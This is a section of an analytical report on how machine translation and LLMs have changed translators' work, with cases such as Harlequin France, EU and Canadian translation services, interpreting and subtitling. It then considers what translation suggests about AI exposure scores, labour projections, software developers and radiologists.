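HarperCollins France publishes Harlequin's romance novels in French. In December 2025, the French literary translators' association, ATLF (2025), and a campaign group, En chair et en os, announced that several dozen regular Harlequin translators had been told by phone that their current contracts with the publisher would be their last. They said an outside agency, Fluent Planet, would put the novels through MT and hire freelancers to post-edit them. The association knew of no other French publisher that had done this on a large scale. Because these translators count as authors, not employees, they had no right to notice or unemployment benefit.

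HarperCollins France told Publishers Weekly (2026) that it was "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet, whose experienced translators used AI for part of their work, and that no Harlequin collection had been "translated solely using machine translation". This is consistent with the account of the translators, who had described post-editing. The two sides disagree about scale, since ATLF says that Harlequin is giving up human translation one collection after another. Ending work with dozens of translators seems to go further than a test would require.

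The publisher pointed to falling sales and to the cover price of one of its series, €4.99, which it wanted to keep low. It didn't argue that the machine wrote as well as its translators. Translating series romance was literary translation, and it gave some translators a regular income, but forecasters who called literature safe were probably thinking of prize-winning novels.

In Germany, translators have received offers of two to eight euros a page for post-editing books. A standard page has roughly 270 words, so this is about 1 to 3 cents a word, compared with the 6 cents that Belgian agencies paid on average for post-editing. To earn €30 an hour at the lowest rate, a post-editor would have to finish 15 pages, or about 4,000 words, every hour. The translators in Merali's experiment managed 770 words an hour with an LLM, so two euros a page is too little to pay for a careful comparison with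 the original.

Some machine-translated books won't take work from translators, because no publisher would have paid for a human translation. An Estonian translation of a twenty-year-old thriller might be one example. Publishers Weekly names two start-ups, GlobeScribe and Ailaysa, that offer to translate publishers' older titles into languages with little training data.

Publishers also still bring out many translations. Catalan News' *Record 385 books translated from Catalan into other languages in 2025* (2026) reports a new peak after a decade of growth, with a third of the books translated into Spanish and record numbers into other languages. This is good evidence of demand for translated literature but weaker evidence of demand for literary translators, because a count of titles doesn't show how the publishers had them translated or what they paid.

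Style protected some commercial writing for a while, since demand for transcreation on one freelance marketplace fell only after ChatGPT's release. At Harlequin, style stopped protecting translators because of a buyer's budget, and they could have lost this work even if the software had stopped improving.

### The European Commission

The European Commission's translation service should be one of the safest places for translators to work, because a 1958 regulation requires EU laws to appear in all the official languages, now 24. According to the Commission, every version has the same legal effect, so a translator's mistake in any of them becomes part of the law.

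The law has protected the volume of translation better than the number of staff. CEPA, a think tank, reports that output rose from 2 million pages in 2013 to 2.5 million in 2022, while the number of permanent translators fell from 2,450 to around 2,000. The staff figures probably include more than translators, since *Interesting article about the role of MT at the EU’s translation department*, a forum post quoting Politico, gives the same numbers for all permanent staff. Output per employee rose by about half, partly because outsourcing grew from 26% to 36% of pages. In-house output per employee rose by about a third.

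The next table compares the two most recent years, using the European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) and *Key figures for 2025* (2026). The split between staff and contractors and the number of language experts are calculated from rounded percentages.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages translated | 2,344,000 | 2,499,000 | +7% |
| Pages translated in-house | 1,641,000 | 1,599,000 | −3% |
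| Pages translated by contractors | 703,000 | 900,000 | +28% |
| All staff | 1,944 | 1,895 | −3% |
| Language experts | 1,360 | 1,290 | −5% |

The staff shrank in 2025, but in-house output shrank by about as much. All the growth went to contractors, whose share returned to its 2023 level. So the latest fall in staff doesn't show that software made employees faster. Contractors may well be using MT, and the freelancers who work for them may be earning less per page than before.

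The type of document seems to matter. In 2023, the Commission decided to publish machine translations of some press releases without a human check, to reach journalists sooner and in more languages, according to Politico Europe's *EU gives more power to AI translation machines* (2023). Press releases have no legal force, so nobody can take the Commission to court over a bad translation.

The Commission's percentages imply that its translation service handled about 110,000 more pages of law-making in 2025 than in 2024, but about 70,000 fewer pages of web content, speeches and other external communication. This is consistent with legal duty protecting translators' work. One year's change is weak evidence, though, because the volume of each type also depends on the Commission's political activity.

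Some cuts in translation departments affect support staff rather than translators. *LING Restructuring* (2026), by the EU staff union Union Syndicale, protests against the loss of 46 secretarial and clerical posts in 23 language units, with only 12 of them kept in a mobile team. Management justified the cuts by citing a new document format, not MT.

### When departments pay for their own translations

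The Translation Centre that Horváth directs gets its income from the EU agencies that order translations, and those agencies can order less. The Centre expects its clients to pay €39.5 million in 2027, down from €43.6 million in 2026, and may need €8.5 million from the EU budget to cover its costs. It plans to spend 12% less on outside translators in 2027 than in 2026, and attributes the saving to better use of its own staff and translation tools.

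Lower revenue doesn't necessarily mean fewer pages, since post-editing usually costs clients less. Post-edited pages made up 9% of the Centre's output in 2021, and its target for 2027 is 70%. The Centre had 233 authorized posts in 2009 and 193 in 2025, but employed 162 officials and temporary staff at the end of that year. It says it has saved money by not replacing some people who retired. Horváth's forecast that technology won't replace human expertise could still be right, but the Centre is already paying for less of that expertise.

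Canada's Translation Bureau, which translates for federal departments that must serve the public in English and French, is in a similar position. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reports that the Bureau's business plan for 2025 to 2030 would cut 339 jobs by not replacing people who leave. CFJC Today's *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau* (2025) put the cut at almost a quarter of the workforce. Some of the jobs are administrative or managerial, and the government says the number could change with demand.

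The plan gives "an overall drop" in demand as the reason. Departments were using free online tools or paying for their own AI systems. They had begun to leave the Bureau before the government had a tool to offer all of them, since the plan was public by March 2025 and the general rollout of the government's system, GCtranslate, began only in April 2026. Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) presents the system as a service for routine text, with the Bureau's translators keeping the complex work. GCtranslate, which was trained on the Bureau's past translations, had translated more than 300 million words by June 2026.

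Confidentiality has given translators little protection in Canada or at the European Commission, because both have secure machine translation systems. An official who can't put a draft contract into a public website can use GCtranslate in Canada or eTranslation at the Commission. In 2025, eTranslation produced 890 million pages, about 350 times as many as the Commission's translation service. Some Canadian departments used free tools despite the confidentiality risk.

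The new system's quality hasn't settled the matter either. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports that the system made many errors in its first six months. More than 90% of federal translation is from English into French, according to the translators' union, so French speakers suffer most from bad translations. The officials who order translations are often English speakers, who save time and money and may not notice the errors. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, wants a qualified professional involved whenever the government uses AI to translate. Making that a binding rule would protect some checking work, though probably not all 339 jobs.

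### Languages with little data

A legal duty to translate can create jobs, as happened with Irish. Until 2022, EU institutions did not have to translate everything into Irish, and in 2020 only 1.1% of documents were available in the language. As that exemption ended, the number of Irish-language staff rose from 58 in 2015 to 200 in 2022, according to European Movement Ireland. In 2023, one person told Politico that "Irish students have loads of offers" from the Commission.

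The shortage of translated Irish text for training MT also seemed to protect Irish translators, but every regulation translated into Irish adds to the supply. *Empowering Europe with Language Data for European AI* (Christos Ellinides, 2026) describes the EU's archive as holding 2 billion sentences in all the official languages, with 400,000 more added every day. Slator reports that in July 2026 the Commission released an open LLM based on this archive, partly to improve AI in languages that other models cover badly.

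A shortage of training data had protected translators into Irish, and their own work has therefore been reducing that shortage. They still have legal protection because the EU must publish its laws in Irish. MT will probably take longer to become usable for languages without such an archive, such as Maasai, but far fewer institutions pay for translation in those languages.

### Interpreting

Software has clearly improved at translating live speech. In 2025, Apple and Google both released tools that translate conversations or video meetings as people talk. A tourist or a sales team can now manage without an interpreter in situations where they would have struggled in 2017.

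Professional buyers have moved more slowly. The Canadian bureau that is putting machine translation of documents on officials' computers has promised only to "explore" AI for interpreting. Citing limited resources and a shortage of qualified people, the European Parliament voted in 2024 to continue without full Irish interpreting in its committees rather than use machine interpreting.

Caution about machine translation is reasonable in a courtroom or hospital. A reader can go back and check a strange sentence in a document, but a patient who is told the wrong dose may take it before anyone notices the error. An interpreter can see that the patient looks confused and ask the doctor to explain again. Software might learn to do this too, but a hospital would have to trust it to do so every time, even with frightened patients who speak in dialect.

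Some laws also specify who must do this work. A 1978 statute requires US federal judges to use a certified interpreter, or another qualified interpreter if no certified one is available. The US health department's 2024 rule against discrimination in health care required a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical text. These rules are stronger than the EU's language law, which requires a translation but doesn't require a person to produce or check it.

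Sign language interpreters have further protection from machine translation. Software has to follow a signer's hands, face and body on video, and produce signing that a deaf person can understand. Developers have little material to train it on because sign languages have no widely used written form.

Demand for human interpreting helps support two of the industry's five biggest companies, LanguageLine and Sorenson. The US job count combines translators and interpreters, so it doesn't give separate figures for court, medical and sign language interpreters. Slow progress in software doesn't make their jobs secure. American schools seem to have cut interpreting jobs since 2021, and a school can cut these jobs for lack of money even if software can't do the work.

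### Subtitles and games

Subtitling looked difficult to automate because a subtitle has to fit the picture, the joke and the few seconds it is on screen. The largest European survey of the people who do this work is *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas, 2026). Translators answered it between June and September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it can serve as a baseline for later surveys but can't show how LLMs affected their work.

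The final sample had 1,841 respondents from 23 countries. They were highly educated but often had insecure work, and more experienced translators didn't earn much more than others. So if a survey in 2027 finds poor conditions among subtitlers, AI won't be the only explanation. Nikolić and colleagues also describe a streaming boom during the pandemic, followed by sharp cuts to production budgets.

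Subtitlers were fairly calm about AI. In a Bulgarian study from 2022, translators saw it "as a helpful assistant". But a researcher who interviewed a dozen freelance subtitlers in Thailand every six months from 2017 to 2019 found that MT had already lowered rates and that some experienced subtitlers had left. The streaming companies' suppliers were using software that couldn't yet handle jokes and paying people less to correct its output.

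Video games pose an extra difficulty because translators often receive dialogue in a spreadsheet without knowing who is speaking or what is on screen. Without that context, even a better model can't tell whether "Fire!" is an order to shoot or a warning. But a studio could give the missing information to a machine as easily as to a person.

### Why some work persists

A high cost of error protects human work only until machine translation becomes reliable enough. Suppose a company can have a machine-translated contract checked for €500, and one contract in a hundred contains a mistake that would cost €1 million. Skipping the check means an expected loss of €10,000, so the company should pay for it. If the software becomes ten times as reliable, the expected loss falls to €1,000 and the check is still worth buying. If it becomes a hundred times as reliable, the expected loss falls to €100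 and the company may well stop checking. For a brochure in which the worst mistake would cost €20,000, the check isn't worth €500 even at the original error rate.

Legal translators could therefore keep their work through years of improvement in MT and then lose much of it quite quickly. For now, careful buyers are still paying for legal translation. In June 2025, the European Central Bank's *Provision of legal translation, and other related activities* (2025) announced the award of contracts covering eleven EU languages. The notice shows that the bank wants outside legal translators available, but it doesn't show how much work they will get or how much of it will be post-editing.

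Some buyers who can't read a translation pay for a professional, as might be expected, because they have no other way of knowing that it is right. They are especially likely to do so if a mistake would cost them money. Others may see no need to pay for the removal of errors they can't see, particularly when other people suffer the consequences. For example, an English-speaking manager in Ottawa and a company signing a contract in Estonian are equally unable to judge the text, but only the company risks its own money.

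Legal requirements have protected jobs best where they specify a human being. A law that requires only a text in 24 languages will keep translation going, but the institution can produce that text with fewer employees. A law that requires a certified interpreter keeps a person in the courtroom however good the software gets, until legislators change it. They could do that because the machines have improved, because there aren't enough interpreters, or to save money.

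## What translation can tell us about forecasts for other occupations

Economists know far more about what AI did to translators than about what it is doing to most other workers. Forecasts for other occupations usually rest on exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with, or on the argument that other office workers will be affected as translators were. Economists can use translators' experience to check both.

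### How three studies scored translators

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first picked 70 occupations they felt sure about, marking each 1 if computers could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They then took nine ratings of each occupation from O\*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. The ratings covered things computers were bad at, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. They fitted a statistical model to the marks and ratings of the 70 occupations and used it to give all 702 a probability.

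Translators weren't among the 70 occupations. The model gave them a 0.38 probability of automation, the same as people who pack goods by hand. That made them the 265th safest occupation and put them in the medium-risk group. Writers and authors got 0.038.

The translators' score is surprising because Frey and Osborne used machine translation as an example of computers moving into skilled work. They pointed out that Google could test its system against United Nations documents that experts had translated into six languages. But none of the nine ratings measured how much training data existed, so the score left out what made translation easier to automate than other skilled work.

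*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) rated tasks instead of whole jobs. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They counted a task as directly exposed if an LLM could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality, and put tasks that would also need extra software in a separate category. Human raters judged 76.5% of translators' tasks to be directly exposed, the highest share of any occupation and more than five times the average. When tasks that needed extra software were added at half weight, translators scored 82.4% and came third, behind survey researchers and writers. These percentages would fit a list of 17 tasks, with 13 directly exposed, two needing extra software and two not exposed. The ranking depends on who does the rating, however, and when GPT-4 did it, translators were not in the top five for direct exposure.

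*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) scored occupations using what people actually did with AI. The researchers, all at Microsoft, took about 200,000 conversations that Americans had with the company's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. An LLM matched each conversation to work activities from a list of 332. An activity that came up often enough added to the score of every occupation that involves it. The amount was its importance to the occupation, multiplied by how often Copilot completed the user's task and by how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. For example, an activity that makes up half of a job, with rates of 80% and 60%, would add 0.24 (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6).

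Translators had the highest score, 0.49. This doesn't mean that AI could do 49% of their job, because the scores depend heavily on how much use the researchers required before they counted an activity. The users also didn't have to be translators, so a tourist who asked Copilot to translate a menu may have raised the score.

| Study | What the score measures | Translators' score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
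| Frey and Osborne | Probability that computers could do the whole job | 0.38 | 265th safest of 702 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Share of tasks an LLM could do in half the time | 76.5% | Most exposed |
| Eloundou and colleagues | The same, plus half of the tasks that need extra software | 82.4% | Third most exposed |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Overlap with what people successfully use Copilot for | 0.49 | Most exposed |

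The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combines the scores from the two later studies with three other measures. BLS ranks each occupation within each source and sorts the results into four categories, from low to very high. Translators are presumably in one of the top two categories, since they rank at or near the top in two of the five sources.

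### Did the scores fit what happened?

None of these researchers claimed to predict how many jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne thought high-risk occupations might be automatable in "a decade or two" but didn't estimate how many jobs employers would automate. Eloundou and colleagues gave no dates and didn't distinguish tasks that AI would take over from tasks it would help with. Tomlinson and colleagues wrote that it would be "a mistake" to conclude that workers in high-scoring occupations will lose jobs or wages. They gave the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of American bank tellers but led to more teller jobs, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

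The scores can still be useful if high-scoring occupations tend to do worse than low-scoring ones. By that standard, Frey and Osborne's model probably rated translators as too safe. Between 2019 and 2025, employment of translators and interpreters in the US fell by 13%, while total employment grew. The two later studies put translators at or near the top, which fits these job losses better. But Google had been offering its own free MT system since 2006, so the raters were recognizing a change that had already begun.

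The raters also seem to have overestimated how much time an LLM would save. In Merali's 2024 experiment, LLMs saved translators 31% of their time, less than the 50% the raters had in mind. By then, translators on one freelance marketplace had already lost perhaps 30% of their jobs, mainly because clients stopped hiring a translator at all. A measure of time saved per task doesn't capture that loss.

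A translator in 2023 also couldn't have used a high score to predict how large the loss would be, when it would come or what form it would take, because everyone in the occupation had the same score and their outcomes varied. Over the next two years, the number of translators and interpreters on American payrolls stayed at about 53,200. New translation projects on the big online marketplaces fell by almost half, and Belgian agencies were paying 40% less per word for post-editing than for translation. Harlequin's French translators kept their work until the end of 2025, while clients with short, simple texts had begun leaving in 2016. Some translators found other work. Qiao and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, translation's share of the jobs freelance translators accepted fell by 5.7 percentage points compared with the control group.

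The scores aren't much more accurate for other occupations. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared scores with changes in American employment between 2019 and 2024. Employment rose by 4% in the occupations with the highest Microsoft scores and fell by 1% in those with the lowest. Frey and Osborne's older ratings were somewhat more accurate. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in medium-risk ones, and both groups did worse than low-risk occupations.

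The high-risk average depends on one small occupation, fashion models, whose numbers rose 131%. Without them, high-risk occupations also lost about 6% on average. The test covers only 70 occupations, all from the two ends of Microsoft's list, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. The result is still a reason not to treat a score as a forecast of jobs, especially over a few years.

### How BLS uses AI in its projections

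In slides on generative AI, the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes using published exposure scores, most recently those of Eloundou and colleagues, to identify the occupations AI was most likely to affect. Its economists then study these occupations more closely and decide whether the evidence justifies changing a projection, so the bureau doesn't turn the scores into numbers of jobs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts few of its employment projections specifically for AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the projections assume technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. BLS makes further adjustments only where it finds "convincing evidence for a change". In the 2025–35 edition, it concentrated these in a few fields, including computing, law, office work, and the arts and media group, which includes translators.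 It acknowledges that AI might make technology advance faster than before.

In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, BLS economists Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) defend this caution with two earlier cases. In the 2010s, BLS decided not to lower its projections for truck drivers to account for self-driving vehicles. The number of heavy-truck drivers then rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. In the other case, BLS projected that employment of people who developed photographs would fall 23.6% between 2004 and 2014 because digital cameras were replacing film, although the employment data didn't yet show a decline.

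The second case is less reassuring than Machovec and colleagues suggest. The number of photographic process workers fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800, almost three times as much as BLS had projected. BLS had recognized the technology and correctly predicted a decline, but expected most of the jobs to survive. Its general record doesn't establish how well it would predict a sudden fall in another occupation. BLS correctly predicted whether employment would grow or decline in 19 of 22 major occupational groups (86%) between 2014 and 2024, but predicting growth for every group would have been correct for 18.

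Machovec and colleagues write that new technology tends to displace workers more slowly than technologists expect. Among employees, translation mostly fits this pattern. Payroll jobs for translators and interpreters grew for years after Google Translate became free, and they have fallen only slowly since 2019. But BLS would have difficulty detecting a faster decline among freelancers, because it still counts a freelancer whose work has halved as one job.

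### The argument from translators to other workers

The Financial Times asks whether translators are a special case or whether many other knowledge workers will have a similar experience. Eloundou and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that jobs might first become more precarious, with writers becoming freelancers, for example, before machines took them over completely.

The case for expecting this elsewhere rests on the claims that translators faced capable AI before most other workers did, that their pay and volume of work weakened before their numbers fell, and that other occupations will go through the same stages in the same order.

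Translators faced capable AI before other office workers did. Neural machine translation reached the main public services in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. If other office workers are six years behind, they are now roughly where translators were in 2020, when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics still projected 24% growth in translator jobs over the next decade. On this view, steady employment among accountants or lawyers today is weak evidence that their jobs are safe.

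This timetable may be too long, because the software of 2016 could only translate. Translators had a decade to adjust partly because MT improved gradually and stayed poor at anything unusual. An accountant whose firm adopts AI in 2026 gets a far more capable system from the start, one that can also use other software, and might have only two or three years to adjust.

Change could also come more slowly in other occupations. Since the 1990s, language companies had been dividing documents into segments and paying less for the easy ones, so they could add better machine translation to an existing process. Most employers have no such process, so they would first have to work out which parts of a job to hand over to a machine and who would check the results. The six-year lead is therefore a poor basis for predicting when other occupations will change.

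Among freelance translators, pay and volume of work fell before headcount, since many have stayed in the profession with less work and lower rates. Among American employees, though, headcount has fallen much faster than pay.

The difference probably arises because employers find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut a salary. Some of the high-risk occupations that Broady and colleagues examined fit this explanation.

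| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | Change in jobs, 2019–24 | Change in average wage, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% | +22% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | −47% | +28% |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | −33% | +22% |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | +9% | +20% |

American consumer prices rose by about 23% over the same period, so pay in the three shrinking occupations roughly kept up with inflation or beat it while a third to a half of the jobs disappeared. Average pay may overstate how well wages held up if the lowest-paid workers left first. Even so, anyone watching wages for an early warning would have missed these losses. For salaried workers, the first sign is more likely to be a fall in hiring. Tomlinson and colleagues describe the early evidence as mixed. Some studies found little or no effect of AI on pay, hours or unemployment, while another found less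 hiring of young workers in particular roles.

The best reason to doubt that other occupations will follow translation is that translation is unusually close to what LLMs do. A translator receives text and returns text, and the network design behind ChatGPT was first built for machine translation. The Financial Times wrote that it is hard to think of a job that more closely resembles the workings of an LLM.

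Many translators deliver only text, so a client who gets an acceptable translation from a machine no longer needs them. Nurses write text too, but a hospital that automates their notes still needs nurses for their other work. Exposure scores capture this difference poorly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, all five sources it combined treat a job as a set of separate parts and ignore how the parts depend on each other.

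The argument is therefore much stronger for some workers than for office workers in general. Copywriters, illustrators and transcribers often work freelance, deliver a finished file and charge by the piece, and their clients can try a machine on one small job at almost no risk. For these workers, translation is a good guide to what to measure. Rates and the number of orders are better measures than a count of workers, which could stay level for years while incomes fell. Translation is a much poorer guide to what will happen in jobs such as hospital management.

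### Software developers

Developers are a harder test because, like translators, they produce text that LLMs can write, but the Financial Times found that AI had made many experienced developers' jobs better. It attributes the difference to which part of the work AI takes over. Typing code is a laborious way to carry out a solution the developer has already worked out. When AI agents do the typing, developers can spend more time deciding what to build and coordinating people and agents. In translation, the machine takes over the search for the right words, which many translators enjoyed, and leaves them to check the result.

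In 2013, Frey and Osborne's model gave applications developers a 0.042 probability of automation and computer programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs, a probability of 0.48.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the software doesn't determine how people divide the work. Translators who choose to use MT can decide what to give it, but post-editors can't. Developers have mostly had that choice, giving the AI instructions themselves.

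That could change. Broady and colleagues report that Spotify announced that most of its developers no longer need to write code and only review what AI has written, which sounds much like post-editing. Developers have one advantage as reviewers, which is that they can run a program to test whether it works, whereas a translator has to read every sentence. But automatic tests also make it easier for a company to do without the reviewer.

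Demand may matter more than the division of work. Machovec and colleagues argued that AI could make software cheaper and so increase demand for it, and BLS projected 17.9% growth in developers' jobs between 2023 and 2033. Optimists about translation made the same argument, but machines did most of the extra translation. Software may be different, since a company that can afford ten times as many programs may need more people to decide what those programs should do. Machovec and colleagues saw no clear evidence that productivity gains would outweigh demand, but there was also no clear evidence that demand would outweigh productivity gains.

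BLS has since become less optimistic about computing. Its 2023–33 edition projected 11.7% growth for computer occupations. TechInformed reports that the latest projection is 7% for computer and mathematical occupations together, even though that includes 35% growth for data scientists. BLS's projection for translators also fell before the official count showed a clear result. Developers' experience so far shows that capable AI can improve a job that resembles translation in many ways, but developers have worked with capable agents for much less time than translators have worked with MT.

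### Radiologists

In November 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. American radiology training programs offered a record number of places in 2025. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of analyzing images.

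The 2016 radiology forecast combined a claim about software's quality with career advice that didn't follow from it. Software can match a radiologist at finding one disease on a scan and still be unable to do the rest of the job, which includes choosing the right scan, comparing it with the patient's history and discussing the result with other doctors. A student who took the advice would have given up a well-paid career because of a forecast about one part of it.

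Frey and Osborne came closer, but without any insight into radiology. They treated physicians and surgeons as a single occupation and labeled it as one that computers couldn't take over, and their model gave it a 0.0042 probability of automation. The newer scores are little help with radiologists because Tomlinson and colleagues studied a chatbot that people mostly used for text, not software that reads scans.

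Radiologists also have protections that most translators lack. In most countries anyone can sell translations, and a client can switch to a machine without permission. A hospital usually needs a licensed doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and patients can't easily take their scans elsewhere to save money. Radiologists are more like certified court interpreters, whose work depends on a rule that requires a qualified person. If regulators allowed software to clear normal scans without a doctor, hospitals could need fewer radiologists even if the software got no better.

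Some radiologists work more like translators. They read scans remotely for several hospitals, and some are paid by the scan. A company that employs them could have software draft each report, then offer the radiologist less per scan to check it. If radiology follows translation, fees for this remote work should fall well before hospitals begin to cut salaried posts.
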